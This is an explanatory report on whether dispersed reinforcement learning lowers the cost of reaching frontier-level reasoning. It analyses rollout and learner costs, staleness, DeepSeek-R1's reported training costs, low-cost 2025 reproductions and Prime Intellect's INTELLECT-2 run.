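# Dispersed reinforcement learning and the capital barrier to frontier-level reasoning

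## What would have to be cheaper, and what counts as the frontier

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RL to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months.

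An RL run starts from an already trained model, called the base model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights) anyone can download and train further, subject to a licence. Much of the computing in an RL run goes into rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task, and software scores each attempt. Rollouts hardly depend on one another, so in dispersed RL, rented machines on different continents produce them while a central group of machines updates the model.

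If the base model is free to download and the rollouts can run on whatever hardware is for rent, a small company, a university or an open community might reproduce the reasoning gains of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without owning comparable data centres. Whether they can depends on which costs dispersal lowers and what counts as reproducing those gains.

### Why people expect a few labs to stay ahead

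The usual argument starts from computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much computing to train and serve, and that open models only partly offset this because they need computing too (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It considers how a lab with a tenth of the computing might compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leading labs' methods, or training on their outputs, and judges that all of these together probably fall short. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

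Much AI policy relies on the same expectation that only a few companies will operate at the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can keep track of frontier firms without a large increase in state capacity, partly because there are few of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines laws that would add audits and outside evaluators. Tracking companies, getting them to agree and auditing them all become harder as their number grows. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that policies that rely on a concentrated industry and scarce computing become less effective if either condition fades.

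Fireworks AI, a company that rents out model-serving capacity, disputes that RL needs one giant cluster. It argues that this belief comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and that RL has different needs. The company sells the alternative, so its enthusiasm warrants some skepticism, but its technical point is good because of how the RL loop works.

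### One step of the loop

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, had the model write 16 rollouts for each problem, every one up to 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Software compares each final answer with the correct one and gives, say, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then compares the scores within the group:

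advantage of a rollout = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The learner, a tightly connected cluster of GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), changes the weights to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step begins. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update, so a run needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

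Those problems come from RL environments, which are sets of tasks with the software that runs the model's actions and scores the results. A mathematics environment can be little more than an answer checker. A programming environment may need a separate simulated computer for each rollout, with a code base and tests, and these computers can run on ordinary processors far from any GPU. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding company Cursor spread the RL run for its Composer 2 model over three GPU regions and four regions of ordinary processors.

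Finished rollouts are small files, but every machine that generates them needs the new weights after each update. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that means sending about 16 gigabytes to each machine. Ruan and colleagues put the transfer at 1.3 seconds on a fast data-centre network and 128 seconds on a 1-gigabit link, while generating the rollouts took 45 seconds. Machines on the slower link would therefore spend most of their time downloading.

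Dispersed RL can still work because one update changes very little of the model. Ruan and colleagues found that only about 1 to 3 percent of parameters differed after a step at the precision the rollout machines use, so the learner can send just the differences. Fireworks AI reports using the same method at large scale, with an average update of 20.3 gibibytes instead of a full copy of 1,024 gibibytes.

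The learner is much harder to spread across sites. Its GPUs work together on each update, each holding part of the model or part of the batch, and they have to exchange intermediate results before any of them can finish. Data centres connect such GPUs at 100 gigabits per second or more, while links between cloud providers typically offer 1 to 10. Song and colleagues keep their learner in one place and leave geographically replicated learners to future work. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a platform that also keeps one central learner, although scattered contributors generate its rollouts and others verify them.

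### Idle time and staleness

In the simplest version of the loop, the learner is idle until the last rollout of the batch arrives, and the rollout machines are then idle until they receive the new weights. Reasoning models increase this idle time because a few of their rollouts run far longer than the rest. In tests for *ReFlow* (2026) with a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, this kind of waiting took up to 60 percent of the time of a training step.

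Asynchronous RL generates rollouts and trains the model at the same time. Rollout machines keep generating with whatever weights they have, and the learner keeps updating with whatever rollouts have come in. As a result, rollouts can be stale. Staleness is the number of updates between the model version that generated a rollout and the learner's current version. If version 40 generated a rollout and the learner has reached version 43 when it uses it, the staleness is three. The scores then describe the behavior of a slightly different model from the one being updated. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such runs often need a correction for this mismatch.

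Part of the staleness builds up while a long rollout is in progress, and part while the finished rollout sits in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the two and finds that permitting more lag slowed the early learning of an 8-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues discarded anything older than a fixed limit. With limits of three, four and six updates, their 8-billion-parameter model finished within roughly 5 percent of the version trained in strict turns, but with a limit of eleven, training broke down. They warn that the safe range may depend on the task.

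Some tolerance for staleness is what makes distance affordable. Song and colleagues give a rule for how fast the rollout machines must work to keep the learner busy:

required rollouts per minute = k × R ÷ (k × T − B)

Here R is the number of rollouts each update consumes, T the minutes an update takes, B the minutes it takes to deliver new weights, and k the number of updates between deliveries. Say an update takes 10 minutes and 2,000 rollouts, and delivery takes 5 minutes. Sending weights after every update requires 400 rollouts a minute. Sending them after every second update requires 267, and after every fifth, 222. Instant delivery would require 200. A slow network therefore requires extra rollout machines, but sending weights less often eliminates the need for most of them, as long as the model still learns from older rollouts.

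### The whole bill

None of this settles what a result costs. The total cost is everything spent to get it:

total cost = base model + learner + rollouts + environments + experiments + staff

Dispersal acts on some of these terms and leaves others alone.

| Term | What the money buys | Effect of dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training the starting model | None; an open-weight release moves this bill to the publisher |
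| Learner | Tightly connected GPUs | Small; they stay together, but the cluster can be smaller |
| Rollouts | GPUs that generate attempts | Large; they can be anywhere, and of a cheaper kind |
| Environments | Tasks, scoring software, machines to run them | Only on where the machines stand |
| Experiments | Trial runs, failed runs, synthetic data | Only on the rollouts within them |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | None, or a little extra work |

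The experiments that precede a final training run are expensive and easy to leave out of cost estimates. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of three companies' research computing budgets went to the final runs behind released models. The share was 9.6 percent of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 percent for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. A follower ought to need fewer experiments, since the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no strong conclusion from three uncertain data points. Still, quoting the price of a final run as the price of a model probably leaves out most of the computing.

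Salaries add to the cost of renting GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, so ten of them cost about $3.5 million a year. A university pays far less but has to compete for the same people.

### One site, money up front, or a large budget

The phrase "too expensive for a small lab" conflates three barriers. The site constraint is the need to have all the GPUs for a run in one place on a fast network. Up-front capital is the money a developer must commit before the run, either to buy hardware or to reserve it long-term. Total cost is the sum above.

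Suppose a run needs 2 million GPU-hours at $2 each. A developer could reserve 1,000 GPUs at one site for 2,000 hours, about 83 days, and commit $4 million before the first rollout. Or it could rent by the hour, with 200 GPUs at one site for the learner and 800 across four other sites for the rollouts. It would then not need to find 1,000 GPUs in one building. It would pay $336,000 a week and could stop after two weeks if the model wasn't learning. The full run would still cost $4 million.

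Prices may differ between the two arrangements. If the 800 rollout GPUs cost only $1 an hour, the bill drops to $2.4 million, a saving of 40 percent. Song and colleagues measured a saving of about a third in a small real run. But if the run is a tenth of the developer's research computing, which is close to the OpenAI figure, the other $36 million is unchanged and the whole programme costs only 4 percent less. The saving is larger if the experiments are themselves RL runs whose rollouts can be dispersed.

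Up-front commitments can make short runs much more expensive. Ruan and colleagues list a cluster of 16 high-end GPUs at $38 an hour with a minimum term of one week. Someone who needs it for 48 hours pays $6,384 for $1,824 worth of use. Two sets of eight GPUs from different providers, billed by the hour at a combined rate of $27, would cost $1,296. Most of that gap comes from the minimum term, which wouldn't affect a run of a week or longer.

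### Three meanings of "frontier-level"

The easiest standard to meet is a past-frontier match, which means reaching a level that the leading labs reached some time ago. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay as the number of days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score on a composite index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These are lags behind public models, and the labs may have had equally good private models earlier. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 to late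 May.

A narrow match means equalling today's leading models in only one domain. Lags vary a lot by domain, and Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to measuring the gap with a single number because it hides which capabilities the open models have matched. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

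A developer that cares about one domain can also reach the frontier in it cheaply. One way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI calculates that when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on a test of science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. These savings are impressive but also suspicious, because a model can do well on one test without being good at much else. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce reasoning across many kinds of task, and expects followers to need their own environments and large-scale RL.

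A general match means equalling today's leading models across domains. On Raschka's figures, no open-weight model matched them on December 3, 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The leaders also keep improving their models while others try to catch up. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood every new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model.

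Amazon is a large firm, so its lag is little evidence of what a university could do with rented GPUs. Evidence of that would have to come from a small developer whose own RL produced the gain over the base model.

The standards also have different implications for the two expectations about a few labs. A steady lag of four months more or less amounts to a durable lead, but it is much more of a problem for governance. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of skill, matching a past frontier is enough to spread the danger, and regulators who watch only the leading labs have four months' warning. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a related distinction. Where extra performance is always valuable, the owners of computing power can entrench their advantage. Where performance has a ceiling, more developers eventually reach it, and a bigger cluster only gets its owner there sooner.

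## DeepSeek-R1 and the low-cost reproductions of 2025

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training beyond the use of large-scale RL. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with mathematics scores close to o1's, along with a paper explaining the method. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (2025), investors dumped technology stocks because they feared for the dominance of leaders such as Nvidia. Around the same time, academic groups announced reasoning models trained for $4,500, $450 or even $30.

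The low prices reported for reasoning models in 2025 were mostly accurate, but each covered only the last step of a longer process, and two of the best-known models had learned from the outputs of a stronger one. Many people concluded from these prices that frontier reasoning had become cheap.

### What DeepSeek spent

News reports in January 2025 put the cost of DeepSeek's model at less than $6 million, as in The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* (2025). That figure matches the one for V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released a month earlier. It was not the cost of R1, which DeepSeek did not give in its January paper on that model.

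V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. R1 started from V3-Base, the version of V3 before its final tuning.

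DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The supplement gives a total of $294,000. This does not include the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 2,783,000 | $5,566,000 |
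| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The $294,000 is consistent with the hardware use that DeepSeek reports. DeepSeek ran 512 GPUs for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours including the data work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of the same order of magnitude for the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, at $530,000 for three weeks on 512 H800s.

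DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as an experiment in RL without worked examples. It gave V3-Base problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and scored the answers with fixed rules. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The 2024 edition has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, alternating RL with fine-tuning on examples. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 for o1. On AIME 2025, which was held after R1's training, R1 scored 75 percent and o1 scored 80.

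Each R1-Zero update used 512 rollouts, and the whole run used about 5.3 million, at a cost of just under four cents each, including the learner's work. DeepSeek generated the rollouts in blocks of 8,192 and used each block for 16 updates. By the last of these updates, the rollouts were 15 updates stale, whereas training broke down at eleven for Song and colleagues' much smaller model. The rollout machines needed new weights only about 650 times in 198 hours, or once every 18 minutes. A schedule like that would suit slow connections, although R1 was not a test of dispersed RL.

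The $294,000 leaves out most of the total cost. Even by DeepSeek's own figures, the RL stage and its data account for only about 5 percent of the combined cost of R1 and V3-Base. The V3 figure also excludes earlier research and trial runs, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* (2025) notes that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and DeepSeek's other experiments for R1. DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 GPUs. It also tried RL on two small base models without success, and abandoned two other training methods, one that scored individual reasoning steps and one that searched through possible solutions as a chess program does.

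The cost figure is also a poor measure of up-front capital. It assumes a notional rent of $2 per GPU-hour, but DeepSeek already had a cluster of 2,048 H800s when it trained V3. A developer without a cluster could in principle have rented 512 GPUs for twelve days, if it could find them and had access to V3-Base. DeepSeek published V3-Base, so that model is now available to everyone.

### Two distilled models

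The cheapest reproductions with good test scores used distillation. A distillation run needs very little computing because there are no rollouts to score during training and no weights to send around.

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Sky-T1* (2025) in early January, before R1. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It collected solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, discarded the wrong ones, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tidy the rest, and kept 17,000. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which cost about $450 at one cloud provider's prices. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7 to 43.3 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released.

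When NovaSky added programming problems to an early training set of mathematics problems, the AIME score fell to 36.7 percent, and the team needed harder problems of both kinds to restore it. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly, and their output was often repetitive.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples. They gathered 59,000 questions and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model to generate a solution to each. They then removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, and picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long solutions. Only about 54 percent of the chosen solutions were correct. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at the hourly rate NovaSky used. That price excludes generating the 59,000 solutions and the many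 comparison runs.

The trained model scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024, and budget forcing raised this to 56.7 percent. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", and the model would often go back and correct a mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 examples and gained little over the selected 1,000. Those 1,000 solutions, almost half of them wrong, probably taught the model to work at length and check itself using mathematics it had already learned in pretraining, and seem unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics.

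Each of these models scored below its teacher. Sky-T1 reached 43.3 percent against QwQ's 50.0, and s1 reached 56.7 against Gemini's 60.0. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 of R1's outputs, reached 72.6 against R1's 79.8. These results are what one would expect if distillation mostly passes on an existing ability, though a student can in principle overtake its teacher. Distillation also requires someone to have already built the stronger model and made its reasoning available.

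### Two models trained with RL

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method to small Qwen2.5 models. Its training script for a 3-billion-parameter model runs on two GPUs. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and a line of code can check each answer.

Pan said that the team had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game", but The Independent reported that researchers had replicated DeepSeek's chatbot for $30. Pan's statement was accurate and useful, since it showed that the RL loop works at a scale any student can afford. But a model that has learned a number game is far less capable than R1, and the $30 figure doesn't indicate what it costs to match a leading lab in mathematics or programming.

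DeepScaleR is the most informative of the four. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who released it in 2025, estimated that repeating R1's training setup would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That is about $83,000 at the hourly price they later paid. They avoided most of this cost by starting from a model of that size that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and by keeping rollouts short at first, raising the limit to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps and to 24,000 after 1,520. The run used 40,000 mathematics problems and took 3,800 A100-hours, which cost about $4,500.

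Reinforcement learning raised DeepScaleR's AIME 2024 score from 28.8 to 43.1 percent, a 14.3-point gain that a small group achieved on a small budget. The model started at 28.8 percent because it had been distilled from R1, so its final score also depended on the $294,000 spent training R1 and the $5.6 million spent earlier on R1's base model.

| Model | Method | Starting model | Hardware | Training cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
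|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 H100s, 19 hours | $450 | 16.7 → 43.3 |
| s1 | Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | About $20 | 26.7 → 56.7 |
| TinyZero | RL | Small Qwen2.5 models | 2 GPUs for the 3B model | Under $30 | Number game only |
| DeepScaleR | RL after distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | 28.8 → 43.1 |

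Small differences in these scores mean little. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by only one problem. Sky-T1 and s1 also started from the same model, which NovaSky scored at 16.7 percent and Muennighoff and colleagues scored at 26.7 percent. The gains of 15 to 30 points are too large to dismiss on these grounds, but claims to have beaten o1-preview by a few points are weak.

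The low-cost reproductions matched o1-preview in competition mathematics but fell well short of it in science. By January 2025 that model was four months old and no longer at the frontier; Muennighoff and colleagues list the full o1 at 74.4 percent on AIME 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, s1 scored 59.6 percent and Sky-T1 56.8, while o1-preview scored between 73 and 75.

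DeepSeek also compared the two methods directly on Qwen2.5-32B. Training the base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps gave 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, while distilling R1 into it gave 72.6 percent. The distilled model also led on GPQA Diamond, by 62.1 to 55.0, and on a programming test, by 57.2 to 40.2. For a small developer that wants a good small model, distillation is the better choice. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing capabilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

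### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

DeepScaleR's 14 points could have come about in two ways. RL might have taught the model to solve problems that had been beyond it, or it might have made the model solve reliably what it could previously solve only now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

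pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of about 92 percent. If RL raises its pass@1 to 60 percent, pass@256 hardly changes. If RL enables the model to solve a problem it could not solve before, both pass@1 and pass@256 should rise.

In Yue and colleagues' tests, it mostly didn't. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

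| | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The RL model did far better on the first try, but with 256 tries the base model, which had no RL training, solved more problems. The same pattern appeared with other model sizes, in programming, and in problems with images. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

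A base model might get a whole-number answer right by luck over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest successes. On AIME 2024, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, gave the same result. They also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the solutions the RL model wrote. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned methods from its teacher that the base model lacked.

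Yue and colleagues conclude that RL as currently practised draws out abilities the base model already has, and even narrows their range. The evidence for the narrowing is weaker. Reinforce++, one of the six RL algorithms they compared, scored about half a point above the base model on pass@256 in all three problem sets. The large drop came only in the longer GRPO run, where the model had started to overfit. Between steps 150 and 450 of that run, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on unseen ones.

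Their runs were also short. At 1,024 rollouts per step, 450 steps produce about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. Yue and colleagues restrict their claim to current methods, and they suggest that larger-scale RL and tasks with many rounds of interaction might overcome the limit.

RL is still useful because a user with a hard problem usually can't tell which of 256 answers is right, and so needs a model that answers correctly on the first try.

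### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence when they ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether an answer was correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The random rewards carried no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must have been in the model already.

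The effect did not carry over to two other open-weight model families, Llama and OLMo 2, which improved little or got worse. It also largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, may favour habits the model already has, and this Qwen model has a helpful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. When shown 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that strong models in general can benefit, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved and the clipping effect looks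 too small to be responsible.

Part of the gain may come from better formatting. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt wording, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially shift the score before training. If a model solves a problem but writes the answer outside the expected format, it gets no credit, so training that only fixes the format will look like better reasoning.

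*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, in which an OLMo 2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. One version included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem with the string, and the other gave the model only the string. The outcomes differed sharply, although neither version contained any mathematics to learn. The paper's proposed explanation is that a prompt can call up useful behavior, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

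All four low-cost reproductions started from Qwen2.5 models, directly or through a distilled version. AIME 2024 took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its problems could have been in the pretraining data. The starting scores of 17 to 29 percent show that the models had not simply memorized the answers. Still, the same recipe might have produced a much smaller gain on a base model from another family.

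DeepSeek faced a related suspicion, that R1's ability came from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says this was unintentional. To test whether RL could work without such data, it ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any public reasoning model existed. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version. RL can therefore produce a substantial gain in a base model that wasn't trained on a reasoning model's outputs. However, the scores are for single attempts and don't show whether the ability was new.

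### Longer runs and staged tasks

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, from the chip company NVIDIA. As *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) summarizes it, long training extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model had done poorly, particularly puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so pretraining leaves a lot of room for improvement. It leaves much less in competition mathematics, because base models have seen huge amounts of it.

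*RL Grokking Recipe* goes further by using artificial programming problems designed so that familiar strategies fail and solutions cannot have leaked into the training data. After several stages of RL, the model solved one family of these problems completely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curricula, which control the order or difficulty of training tasks. Other papers still side with Yue and colleagues, such as *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning: It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* (2026). Cursor's best-of-K result for Composer 2, from a far larger commercial run, is also relevant.

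The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of 16 rollouts has an 81 percent chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6 percent, and the developer pays for about 63 groups to get one with a success. A short run will therefore mostly improve performance on problems the base model can already solve some of the time. Staged tasks help because they split a nearly impossible problem into several difficult ones, and a long run gives rare successes time to accumulate.

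On present evidence, RL can add ability, but the cheap runs of 2025 probably mostly elicited ability their base models already had. No one has shown that RL on a small budget can add ability across many domains rather than just on purpose-built puzzles.

### What elicitation means for the cost barrier

If RL mainly elicits abilities that a model gained in pretraining, the main barrier for a small developer is the base model. DeepSeek's early failures support this. It first tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which gave longer and longer answers, began to repeat themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME. RL worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, suggests that what a model learned in pretraining matters as well as its size.

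Renting cheap GPUs in scattered places lowers the price of rollouts, but it does not fix a weak base model, whose rollouts mostly fail and are wasted. With a strong base model, a few hundred thousand dollars of RL was enough to match o1 in mathematics. Access to frontier-level reasoning would then depend mostly on the supply of open-weight base models. A developer whose best available base model is a generation old would be stuck near that generation's level however many rollouts it could afford.

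If longer runs do add ability, small developers depend less on the publishers of base models but need a bigger RL budget. Dispersal is then worth more, because rollouts make up more of the total cost. A saving of a third, like the one Song and colleagues measured, would have been about $1,500 on DeepScaleR and less than $100,000 on R1-Zero. On a $30 million RL run it would be $10 million, though the developer would still need the other $20 million.

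## Prime Intellect: from scattered volunteers to one rented cluster

DeepSeek trained R1 on its own cluster, and the low-cost reproductions of early 2025 needed so few GPUs that it hardly mattered where they were. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, wanted to train larger models on GPUs scattered among many owners. It raised its first $5.5 million on that plan, as Rowe reported in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (2024).

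In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on rollouts generated on outside contributors' machines. It barely improved on its starting model. Six months later the company released INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model trained on 512 GPUs in a single cluster. Its mathematics scores were close to those of the best open-weight models. Few developers knew more about dispersed RL than Prime Intellect, yet it returned to a single site. Slow connections seem to have been a minor reason for the change.

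### How INTELLECT-2 split the work

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) kept the learner on a trusted cluster and let anyone contribute GPUs to generate rollouts. According to Prime Intellect's launch statement, also titled *INTELLECT-2*, four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough to take part. Trusted machines checked samples of the contributors' work for cheating.

The run was less decentralized than its publicity suggests. The company controlled the software that assigned tasks and the relay servers that distributed new weights. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central task software was a potential single point of failure. They thank 18 contributors by name or online handle, so the group was fairly small.

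For each step, the contributors' machines generated 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming, 4,096 in all, and the learner used them for eight updates. Generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computing as the learner's work, so roughly four-fifths of the computing could happen anywhere. The ratio was this high partly because problems whose rollouts all scored the same didn't count, so the contributors kept generating until they had a full batch. Harder training problems would raise the ratio further, since more rollouts would fail.

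Delivering new weights was slow. A full copy was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines, at about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked rollouts had come back, for a total of 43 minutes from new weights to a usable batch. The learner took about 21 minutes per batch, so it could work through two older batches in the meantime and hardly had to wait.

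This is why Jaghouar and colleagues allowed a staleness of two steps. The same asynchronous design inside one data centre would have run one step behind, so distance added only one more step. Sending only the changed weights, as Ruan and colleagues later did, would have shortened the 14 minutes considerably.

Each step contains eight updates, however, so the rollouts were 16 updates behind when the learner started on a batch and 23 behind when it finished. Song and colleagues' model broke down at 11. These figures are hard to compare because updates differ in size, and INTELLECT-2's were very small because it used a low learning rate and a tight cap on each change.

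Jaghouar and colleagues also tested the effect of stale rollouts beforehand by repeating part of DeepScaleR's training. With rollouts up to four steps old, the model's reward rose just as it did without delay. That model had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most 2,048 tokens per answer, so the test is only modest evidence that a model twenty times larger, writing up to 32,000 tokens, would also tolerate the delay.

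### A gain of about two points

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that had already been trained with RL. After two weeks of runs, the scores had barely changed.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
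| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

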